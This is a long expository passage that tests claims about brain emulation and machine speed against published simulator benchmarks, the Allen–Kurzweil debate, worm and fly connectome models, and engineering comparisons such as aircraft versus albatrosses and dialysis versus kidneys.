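**Reversible computing** could in principle go below the Landauer limit per operation by not erasing bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a machine can calculate an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory for the intermediate results.

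A reversible circuit also has to recover the energy in its wires by changing their voltage gradually. If a wire has resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, and the voltage takes a time *t* to change by *V*, the loss is approximately

energy lost = (*RC* / *t*) × *CV*<sup>2</sup>

when *t* is much longer than *RC*. Taking ten times as long reduces the loss tenfold, so a reversible machine saves the most energy when it runs slowly. Engineers who want both speed and efficiency would need many more circuits working in parallel, with all the extra hardware that requires.

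Experts disagree about whether the savings would survive in practice. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert argued that other energy demands cancel them out and said that statistical physicists now regard the idea as unworkable. Cannell described the field in 2023 as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank joined a start-up called Vaire Computing the following year, and in 2025 the company reported that a test chip had recovered some of the energy its circuits used. The small test circuit is still far from a reversible processor that can run AI models.

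## Brain models that run faster than the brain

Neuroscientists already run models of brain tissue faster than the tissue runs, which tests premise 3 more directly than comparing clock rates does. A model of a small piece of cortex, with about as many synapses per neuron as the living tissue, runs almost 23 times faster than real time. Models of smaller and simpler circuits run 10,000 times faster than real time, which is still far short of a million.

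### How much detail to keep

Kurzweil's two estimates for simulating a brain, 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second, differ only in how detailed the simulation is. Nobody yet knows how much detail a working brain model needs.

Most large simulations use a very simple neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire, which has no dendrites and no shape. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, used a version with only two changing quantities, the voltage *v* (measured from its resting level) and the input *g*:

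d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*) / 20 milliseconds

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 milliseconds

Each arriving spike adds the strength of its synapse to the input *g*. This input raises the voltage *v* and then dies away, and the voltage leaks back towards rest. If *v* passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, *g* and *v* return to zero, and inputs have no effect for 2.2 milliseconds. A spike through a single synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to *g*, which raises *v* by about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. A resting neuron therefore needs about 160 such inputs at once to fire.

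A digital computer solves these equations in small steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds. Simulating 86 billion neurons therefore takes about 8.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> updates per second of brain activity. With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and an average of 3.2 spikes a second, it also has to process 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events. If each update and each event takes about ten arithmetic operations, the total is roughly 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second of brain activity. This matches Kurzweil's lower estimate, although his was for programs that reproduce a region's function rather than simulate billions of simple neurons.

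Real neurons are more complicated, because their dendrites can amplify some combinations of inputs before the signal reaches the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much more complicated. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. The researchers then removed the model's NMDA receptors, which are channels that let neighbouring active synapses boost one another, and found that a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

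If a brain model has to reproduce all of this behaviour, every neuron in it will need as much computing as a small deep network, and Kurzweil's lower estimate is far too low. But the experiment only measured how hard it is to copy one cell closely, and the brain may not rely on everything its cells do. If it doesn't, a cruder copy could work just as well.

### A race to simulate a square millimetre of cortex

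In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface, based on measurements from rats and cats. Its four layers contain about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons. Earlier models had often saved computing time by giving each neuron too few synapses, which can change how the network behaves. Potjans and Diesmann kept the natural number of synapses per neuron, and their model became a standard test for brain simulators.

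Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results. They compared machines by speed relative to real time (seconds of brain activity simulated per second of clock time) and by energy per synaptic event. Each machine also has to produce realistic activity, which researchers check by comparing the neurons' firing rates, and the irregularity and correlations of their spikes, with those in a reference simulation.

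| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4,400 nanojoules |
| 2018 | 12 server computers | 0.4 | 9,900 nanojoules |
| 2018 | 1 graphics processor | 0.5 | 470 nanojoules |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with new software | 1 | 600 nanojoules |
| 2022 | 2 server computers | 1.9 | 480 nanojoules |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 4 | 280 nanojoules |
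| 2023 | 1 graphics processor | 3.7 | 74 nanojoules |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 48 nanojoules |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 13 nanojoules |

In 2018 the model ran between 1.8 and 20 times slower than real time. The slowest machine was SpiNNaker, which engineers at the University of Manchester had designed to simulate neurons in real time. SpiNNaker is neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the organisation of neurons and synapses and usually keeps memory close to the circuits that compute. Its designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, but this model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate. A year later, the same kind of chip ran the model in real time with better software.

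Simulations on graphics processors became faster than real time in 2021. A team at RWTH Aachen University reached 20 times real-time speed by linking 35 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and designing the connections around the traffic of spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that narrowly beat this record with four chips from Graphcore, a company that makes processors for machine learning. The program is also easier to change, since adding a new type of neuron takes only a few seconds of recompiling, whereas an FPGA may need a new circuit design.

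As brain simulators got faster, they mostly became more energy efficient too. A chip draws a lot of power even while it waits for data, so a machine that finishes in half the time at the same power uses half the energy. The simulators got faster mainly by wasting less time and using newer chips, rather than by raising the voltage, which makes a transistor use more energy per switch.

### Why spikes take longer to move than to calculate

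Every step of the simulation has four phases. Each processor core first updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which have fired. The cores then collect these spikes into short lists and send the lists to the cores that store the affected synapses. In the last phase, those cores look up each synapse and add its strength to the input that the target neuron will receive after the correct delay. The shortest delay in the model is one step, so the spikes must arrive before the next step begins.

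Each step requires very little arithmetic. On average, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in any 0.1 milliseconds. But each of those neurons has about 3,900 synapses scattered across the machine, so the cores have to find and add up about 96,000 synaptic strengths.

In the record run, one step takes about 4.4 microseconds, or roughly 8,000 cycles of the chip's clock. The four chips run 35,328 threads, sequences of instructions that can run side by side. Each thread gets one clock cycle in six, or about 1,400 per step. In that time, the average thread updates about two neurons and delivers 2.7 synaptic events. Schöfmann and colleagues found that delivering the spikes took the most time and updating the neurons took the least.

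Uneven work adds further delay because the other threads must wait for the busiest one, which the researchers estimate has to deliver about 18 events in a typical step. They reduced this imbalance by spreading each type of neuron across the machine so that no group of cores received most of the active ones.

The Graphcore chips did so well because of their memory. An ordinary processor often has to wait for synaptic strengths to arrive from separate memory chips. One neuron's synapses also tend to be scattered in memory, so the processor can't simply read a long block in order. A Graphcore chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own small memory beside it, and a core can read any part of its memory in six clock cycles. The program also divides the neurons into groups and arranges the cores in a grid, so that each core stores only the synapses from one group to another. A list of spikes then has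 to reach only one core for each target group.

When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the model over eight chips instead of four, the simulation's best speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. Amdahl's law predicts shrinking gains from extra processors, but it leaves out the time they spend communicating. Here the spikes had farther to travel, and the added delay outweighed any time the extra cores saved.

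Communication is also an obstacle to the next goal, 100 times real time, where each step would have to finish in 1 microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that an older network link takes about 5 microseconds to carry a message between computers, and a modern one takes about half a microsecond. On graphics processors, the delay comes from starting each batch of work, which took at least 2.5 microseconds in one measurement. A leading simulator starts four batches in every step, so it can't go much beyond 10 times real time, even if the calculations themselves take no time.

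Senk and colleagues still think that specialised hardware could reach 100 times real time. In their data for ordinary processors, speed roughly quadruples each time a chip's features halve in size, because smaller features leave room for more transistors. The Aachen machine uses an old 28-nanometre process. If the same rule holds for FPGAs, a process of about 12.5 nanometres would make the machine five times faster, provided its communication links also improved.

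### What the speed costs

The record run delivers about 22 billion synaptic events a second and uses about 290 watts, which is 13 nanojoules per event. The brain uses roughly 29 to 286 femtojoules per event, so the machine uses between 46,000 and 450,000 times as much energy. Senk and colleagues cite a wider range for the brain, 19 to 760 femtojoules, which would put the ratio between 17,000 and 690,000.

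Even this comparison makes the machine look more efficient than it is, because the 290 watts cover only the four Graphcore chips and not the host computer that controls them. Most of the earlier measurements included everything plugged into the wall, so part of the apparent improvement since 2023 comes from counting less equipment.

We can estimate the power needed for a whole brain by assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of synapses. With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, it would be

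290 watts × 10<sup>14</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>8</sup>) ≈ 97 megawatts

A machine with 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would draw nearly a gigawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the smaller machine would use about $85 million of electricity a year. In that year it would simulate 22.7 years of brain activity, at about $3.7 million in electricity per simulated year.

The estimate assumes the simulated neurons fire as often as those in the cortical model, 3.2 times a second. At the lower average of 0.7 spikes a second, the machine would have to deliver less than a quarter as many events, but its power use might not fall by that much because idle circuits also use energy.

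A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out distance. The machine would need about 1.3 million Graphcore chips, and even going from four chips to eight slowed the simulation. A brain-sized version would almost certainly run much slower than 22.7 times real time, unless most of its spikes stayed close to where they started. The long-distance network, host computers and cooling would also need power.

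But Graphcore designed these chips for machine learning, and a chip designed for spikes might do much better. The ratio of 46,000 or more applies to one way of simulating neurons on today's hardware, so it isn't a limit on electronics. It does show that fast brain simulations are currently far less efficient than brains.

### Building the neuron as a circuit

The BrainScaleS machines at Heidelberg University reach much higher speeds because they use a small analog circuit for each neuron instead of calculating what the neuron would do. The circuit's voltage obeys roughly the same equations as the voltage across a cell's membrane. A capacitor stores charge, and the charge leaks away. The time this takes depends on the size of the capacitor and of the leak, and engineers can make it thousands of times shorter than in a living cell. A voltage that would fade over 10 milliseconds in a neuron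 fades in 1 microsecond on a chip that runs 10,000 times faster.

Every neuron and synapse has its own circuit, so they all operate at once, with no time steps to wait for. A larger network runs as fast as a small one if it fits on the hardware. Only the spikes travel as digital signals.

*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes running a version of the Potjans-Diesmann model on BrainScaleS-1, a machine with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. It typically runs at 10,000 times real time, and the researchers used it to simulate more than a year of activity in 53 minutes.

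The researchers had to shrink the model from about 80,000 neurons to 7,712 to fit it on the wafer, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million, less than 1% of the original. One reason is that a single neuron circuit can accept only a limited number of synapses, so the machine has to combine several circuits to make one neuron with many inputs. The wafer also lacked routes for some of the connections. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing ones.

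The hardware's synapses also follow a slightly different equation from those in the original model, and some respond more slowly. Manufacturing differences between circuits cause unintended variation among the neurons. Firing rates were still similar to those in an ordinary simulation of the same shrunken network, but in a second test network the circuits saturated at high rates and the results diverged from the simulation. BrainScaleS-1 users can adjust the settings of its built-in neuron, but they can't switch to a new kind by changing the program, as they could with a digital simulator.

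BrainScaleS-1 also needs about a minute to load a network. After that, changing the synapses or inputs and running 10 seconds of brain activity takes about 10 seconds, even though the machine simulates the activity itself in only a millisecond. Short experiments therefore run at about real time, and the 10,000-fold speedup appears only in long runs.

BrainScaleS-1 handled 162 billion synaptic events a second, about seven times the throughput of the Graphcore chips, although its neurons ran 440 times faster relative to real time. Most of its extra speed came from running a much smaller network. It used at most 12 nanojoules per event, about the same as the Graphcore chips, even though its circuits use a manufacturing process from 1999. Schmidt and colleagues based that figure on the machine's maximum power of 2 kilowatts and expect the true value to be considerably lower.

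A newer design, BrainScaleS-2, runs about 1,000 times faster than real time. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses, so the full cortical model would need more than 2,000 chips. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes how to connect many of these chips and reports a measured delay of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds when a spike travels from one chip to another. This delay makes analog speed hard to scale up. At 1,000 times real time, it is equivalent to about a millisecond in the brain, similar to the delay at a real synapse. At 10,000 times real time, it would be equivalent to 9 to 13 milliseconds, long enough to disrupt many circuits.

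In a full case of 24 neuromorphic chips, the FPGAs that control the chips and pass on their spikes need about 400 watts, more than ten times what the chips use. Ilmberger and Schemmel reused these FPGA boards from the earlier machine to save money, and they expect direct links between chips to be more efficient.

### A fruit fly's brain on twelve chips

The cortical model connects its neurons at random, following measured probabilities, whereas a real brain has specific wiring. In 2024, researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Wang and colleagues put the whole network on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are neuromorphic but digital. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections.

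Real wiring is difficult to fit on a chip because the number of inputs varies so much from neuron to neuron. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number, but one has 10,356, and each core on a Loihi 2 chip has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Many of a neuron's inputs have exactly the same strength, so the researchers had the core store that strength once and use it for all of them. No neuron then needed more than 165 separate entries.

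To test the simulation, the researchers activated about 20 neurons that detect sugar and watched the activity spread. Loihi 2 simulated one second of activity in 54 milliseconds with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and in 12 milliseconds with steps of 1 millisecond. Brian 2, an ordinary simulator, took 4.4 seconds. The firing rates on Loihi 2 mostly matched those from Brian 2, and the researchers traced the differences to simplifications such as capping the strongest synapses.

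The sugar test was unusually easy because only about 0.3% of the neurons fired. The researchers therefore also made every neuron fire at random, at different average rates.

| Average firing rate | Speed with 0.1-millisecond steps | Speed with 1-millisecond steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 spikes a second (sugar test) | 19 times real time | 81 times real time |
| 0.5 spikes a second | 5.3 | 10 |
| 2 spikes a second | 2.2 | 3.0 |
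| 5 spikes a second | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 spikes a second | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 40 spikes a second | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Loihi 2 works mainly when spikes occur, so its speed depends on how quiet the network is. At 10 spikes a second, it ran slower than a real fly's brain. Longer time steps helped a lot in the sugar test but hardly at all in a busy network, where the chip spent most of its time delivering spikes. The cortex fires rarely, partly because spikes use so much energy, so it should suit such hardware better than some busier parts of the brain.

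### A mouse's cortex in detail

Simulations that include more of each neuron's structure are much slower. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model includes each neuron's branches and follows the electrical signals along them. Researchers from the university and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes.

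The program divides each neuron into up to several hundred compartments, each with its own voltage. GeekWire reports that simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds on one of the fastest computers in the world.

The result also gives a rough check on Kurzweil's estimates. Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> in 32 seconds at full capacity. That is slightly more than the 10<sup>19</sup> operations Kurzweil allowed for each second of a detailed simulation of the human brain. Yet the human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses as this model, even using the low count of 10<sup>14</sup>. Programs rarely come close to using a supercomputer's full capacity, so the comparison overstates how much arithmetic the mouse model needs. Still, it suggests that 10<sup>19</sup> may be too low for a simulation this detailed.

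Larger models usually have simpler neurons. One represents 32 areas of the macaque's visual system, with an adapted Potjans-Diesmann model for each. Senk and colleagues note that it can run on both ordinary processors and graphics processors, but far slower than real time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human brain's synaptic strengths alone would fill about a million gigabytes, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain need some of the world's largest computers and rely on heavily simplified wiring, because nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain.

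### What the models leave out

None of the fast runs described above involved learning. Synapse strengths stayed fixed in the cortical model, the fly model and the year-long run on BrainScaleS-1. As the researchers expected, the BrainScaleS-1 network was the same at the end of its year as at the start.

Learning would slow most of these machines down. They would have to write synaptic strengths to memory as well as read them, and some memory-saving methods would stop working. The fly model can store one strength for many inputs only because those inputs never change separately. Some simulators of the cortical model save memory by regenerating synaptic strengths from random numbers as needed, which doesn't work if learning has changed them. Analog hardware should lose less speed, because BrainScaleS-1 already has circuits in each synapse that can support learning.

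Learning is also one of the main reasons neuroscientists want faster simulations. Changes in the brain's wiring can take days or weeks, and at 22.7 times real time, a day of activity takes a little over an hour to simulate. But Senk and colleagues warn that with learning switched on, even the square millimetre of cortex will run more slowly than their results suggest, and that learning in larger models is still out of reach.

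The models also leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole populations of neurons respond, and hormones and other brain cells also affect neurons. According to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, even the mouse model lacks these chemical signals, as well as learning and detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute's version of the announcement describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state.

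The models also don't have to do anything useful. In many of the benchmark runs, a steady current replaces all the input that the square millimetre of cortex would receive from the rest of the brain. The model is tested only on whether its spike statistics are realistic, which is a fairly weak test. Senk and colleagues report that replacing every synaptic strength in a group with the group's average leaves the correlations between neurons unchanged. In a real brain, those differences in strength are thought to hold much of what an animal has learned, so a model could pass the test with none of that information.

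A fast model that learned from experience would, like a sped-up mind, receive input from the real world too slowly. If the model ran at 22.7 times real time, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would supply only 1.3 pictures for each second of the model's activity. Researchers would therefore have to use recordings or simulate the model's body and surroundings at the same speed as its brain.

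## Whether understanding a mechanism lets engineers improve it

The teams that simulate a square millimetre of cortex faster than real time copy its measured connections and check that the simulated spikes look realistic. They don't claim to know what that piece of cortex does. In Kurzweil's argument, by contrast, scientists first discover the brain's principles, and engineers then refine them and run them on faster hardware. The best-known dispute over this approach took place in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011.

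### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without much better software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary by a research group that studies how AI may develop, lists the three ways they saw to get that software: explain the brain in detail, copy one from scans, or build an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, when Kurzweil expects machines to have far surpassed human intelligence.

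They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the central passage, in which they say that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation, so scientists have to revise what they thought they knew. They expected the revisions to end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons. Kurzweil agrees, saying in Edge's *The Singularity* that the brain is "not of infinite complexity", but the two sides disagree about how long understanding the brain will take.

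In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that Allen's complexity brake confuses detail with function. For example, he said, an engineer who wants to build an artificial pancreas doesn't have to simulate every part of every insulin-releasing islet cell. It is enough to understand one such cell, work out what it does and extend that to a large group.

This works for insulin because doctors can say precisely what the job is, which is to keep blood sugar within a certain range. An engineer can then tell which details of the cell to leave out. Nobody can describe the job of a patch of cortex as precisely, so it is much harder to know which details of its cells matter.

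Kurzweil also returned to the size of the genome to reject the claim that every neural circuit is unique. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides, includes his reply that this is impossible because the genome is too small to specify each circuit. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion repeated pattern-recognising circuits.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He wrote that the genome only starts a process and that later interactions keep adding information, so the genome's size doesn't limit how complex the result can be. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

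Kurzweil partly answered this in 2011, when he granted that learning adds a lot of information but pointed out that the same is true of AI systems.

His defence of the timetable is weaker. He compared technical progress to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably while the gas as a whole follows simple laws. The comparison suits the price of computing, but understanding has no agreed unit of measurement. AI Impacts similarly criticises Allen's side for not measuring how slowly brain science is moving.

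Progress in collecting data can be measured. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first map of a whole nervous system and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. They also estimate that recordings of neural activity carry about 100 times more data than in 2008, doubling every two and a half years. This improvement in instruments fits Kurzweil's exponential curve fairly well. But nobody can yet work out what a circuit does from its structure alone, so data have accumulated much faster than explanations, roughly as Allen and Greaves expected.

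Engineers may not need the explanations. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had addressed this in their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses. They said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

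### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much a neuroscientist could learn from perfect data by applying the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a simple processor used in the Apple I. Engineers already understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check every answer.

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. They used this map to write a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment, which is far more detail than anyone can record from a brain. Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

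They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to general circuits, such as adders, that the games use differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

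Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of the paper's five examples has a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only a by-product of the computation. A method that looks for common patterns across all the transistors did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic circuit and stores the result.

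Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from a processor to a brain. They also studied the chip only while the games were starting up, and better-designed tests might have isolated an adder. Still, the chip should have been the easier case, since it has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

The simulator itself supports Cannon's view. It ran real games from a wiring diagram, without any account of what the circuits were for. It worked because the programmers knew exactly how a single transistor behaves. Neuroscientists don't have equivalent knowledge of each neuron.

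The copy was also slow. Jonas and Kording note that it couldn't play a game for any reasonable length of time, even though a modern processor's clock is about a thousand times faster than the original chip's. Ordinary game emulators can run the same games many times faster than the original console. They reproduce what each of the chip's instructions does and ignore the transistors, which their programmers knew they could leave out. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that understanding a system's function lets engineers build a faster version, though someone has to reach that understanding first.

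### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, which they had traced by hand through electron microscope images. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 junctions where current flows directly between cells.

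Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project at MIT to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open that year.

The longest-running attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project that also began in 2011. According to its February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), the working version has 302 identical model neurons and 95 muscles in a soft simulated body. The neurons move the body but get no signals back from it, so the simulated worm can't feel. The project reports that the worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of the real animal's. However, a standard run covers only 15 milliseconds, which is a very short test because a crawling worm takes more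 than a second to complete one bend. The roadmap also lists the tool for checking movement automatically as broken. The project aims to replace the identical neurons with 128 types by September 2026 and to add a response to touch by December 2026.

Other models do some things better. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model described by Zanichelli and colleagues, combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Real worms also search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

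The wiring is only part of the mechanism. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes, so the spiking model neurons that work for cortex would be wrong for the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also affect one another by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. OpenWorm's plan includes 31,479 possible interactions of this kind, about six times the number of chemical synapses on the 1986 map.

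This looks very much like the complexity brake, since each answer exposed another layer. But the worm is finite, and part of the delay came from limited tools and too few researchers. Researchers couldn't control its neurons with light until 2005, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of its neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. A larger effort with today's tools might go much faster.

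A model that behaves correctly may still explain very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took a network based on the worm's wiring and trained a second network to translate its activity into movements of a simulated fruit fly. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. The trained network can make up for the wrong brain, so walking well is weak evidence that a model contains the right one.

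### Explaining, rebuilding and improving

Premise 3 conflates three achievements: explaining how something works, rebuilding it in other materials, and improving it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

In the late 1930s, physicists explained how the sun fuses hydrogen, yet no power station runs on fusion. The explanation was correct, but the sun's enormous gravity holds its fuel together, and engineers have to find another way to confine theirs.

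The chip simulator, by contrast, rebuilt a processor without explaining it. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it an emulation, because it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because it has copied the writing and not the brain that produced it.

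Kurzweil's example of the pancreas shows that engineers can explain and rebuild a mechanism without improving on it. Companies now sell systems that measure sugar under the skin every few minutes, calculate a dose and pump in insulin. In a six-month trial published in 2019, people with type 1 diabetes who used one kept their blood sugar in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group. A healthy pancreas keeps it there nearly all the time. The artificial system is a very good treatment, but it falls short of a healthy pancreas because its sugar readings are delayed and insulin injected under the skin takes much longer to act than insulin released straight into the blood.

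Finally, engineers sometimes do better than nature without rebuilding the natural mechanism at all, as they did with aircraft and solar panels. Comparing these successes with the failures suggests three conditions for a large gain:

1. The principle can be separated from the material it came in.
2. The waste lies in a part that engineers can change.
3. The user doesn't need the advantages that the new design gives up.

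### Birds and aircraft

Engineers can easily apply the principle of a wing without feathers or muscle. Air pushes up on any surface of the right shape that moves through it fast enough, and a propeller or jet can drive that surface forward without flapping.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compares two animals with nine machines. Its main measure is the mass moved times the distance, divided by the energy used. The wandering albatross, the better of the two animals, scores 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, while the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, scores 0.39 to 0.83. Ronny Fernandez (2020) calculated the 747's score from its fuel use of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre. The plane cruises at about 250 metres a second, and AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* gives the bird's average ground speed.

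| | Wandering albatross | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 metres a second | 250 metres a second |
| Energy to move 1 kilogram by 1 kilometre | 330 to 710 joules | 1,200 to 2,600 joules |
| Power per kilogram | 4 to 9 watts | 300 to 640 watts |

The aircraft flies about 21 times faster and uses roughly 2 to 8 times more energy for the same work. It therefore succeeds by Kurzweil's standard of speed but not by his standard of efficiency. *Flights of wonder*, a post about the same study, says "Evolution mostly won".

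The comparison is rough in both directions. The study doesn't count the large amount of energy an albatross takes from the wind. It also treats the whole aircraft as cargo, including its engines and fuel. If a 747 carries 400 people who weigh 100 kilograms each with their luggage, it uses about 12,000 joules to move each kilogram of passengers and luggage one kilometre. The monarch butterfly, however, scores only 0.065 to 0.36, less than the 747. AI Impacts calls the results weak evidence about what either engineers or evolution could achieve, because neither was trying to maximise this measure.

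Passengers accept the extra fuel use because they want to arrive sooner, and they don't need an aircraft that can land on a cliff, find its own food or reproduce. Most of the speed comes from avoiding limits that a bird can't escape, such as its reliance on muscle power and on the food it can catch.

### Leaves and solar panels

Solar panels are also more efficient than leaves. Most plants could at best turn about 4.6% of the energy in sunlight into new plant material, and plants such as maize about 6%. Crops usually store 1% or less over a year. An ordinary silicon panel turns more than 20% into electricity.

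Electricity is easier to make than plant material, so a fairer test has both systems produce a fuel. If a solar panel that converts 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity powers a device that splits water with 70% efficiency, 14% of the energy ends up stored in hydrogen. That is more than twice the theoretical maximum for plants and over ten times what most crops achieve.

Photosynthesis wastes energy in ways that a solar panel can avoid. Leaf pigments absorb only about half the energy in sunlight, and in bright light they collect more than the leaf's chemistry can use. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes binds oxygen instead, and the plant then spends energy undoing the reaction. A solar panel absorbs a wider range of light and doesn't need this chemistry because it makes no sugar.

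Most of this gain didn't come from understanding how leaves work. When Bell Labs announced its silicon solar cell in 1954, biochemists were still working out how plants make sugar. The cell's designers had studied semiconductors, and they reached 6% efficiency straight away.

Biologists have since used their understanding of photosynthesis to improve the plant itself. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter pathway for undoing the enzyme's error, and the plants grew about 40% more in field trials. That is a large gain for a farmer, though much less than the tenfold gain engineers got by using different materials and making a different product.

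A solar panel does lack some of a leaf's advantages. A leaf grows from air, water and a little soil, replaces its worn-out parts and stores energy for the night. Making a panel requires a factory that melts silicon at more than 1,400°C, and the panel typically takes a year or more to generate as much energy as was used to make it. The owner of a power station can accept these drawbacks, but a tree couldn't survive with them.

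### Kidneys and dialysis

The kidney is one of the best-understood organs, and engineers have worked on replacing it since Willem Kolff built a dialysis machine in the 1940s. A kidney first pushes fluid out of the blood through a fine filter. Living cells lining a set of tubes then take back the water, salts and sugar that the body needs, and the rest becomes urine.

Filtering transfers well to other materials. In a dialysis machine, small waste molecules pass from the blood through a membrane into clean fluid. The machine can clear about 250 millilitres of blood a minute, twice the 125 millilitres that a pair of healthy kidneys filters. But a typical patient uses it for only 12 hours a week, while the kidneys never stop:

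kidneys: 0.125 × 60 × 168 = 1,260 litres a week

machine: 0.25 × 60 × 12 = 180 litres a week

A dialysis machine removes waste twice as fast as kidneys do while it runs, but only a seventh as much overall. Even that fraction overstates how well it replaces them, because waste builds up between sessions. It also doesn't do the selective work of the kidneys' tubules or release the hormones that kidneys use to control blood pressure and red blood cell production.

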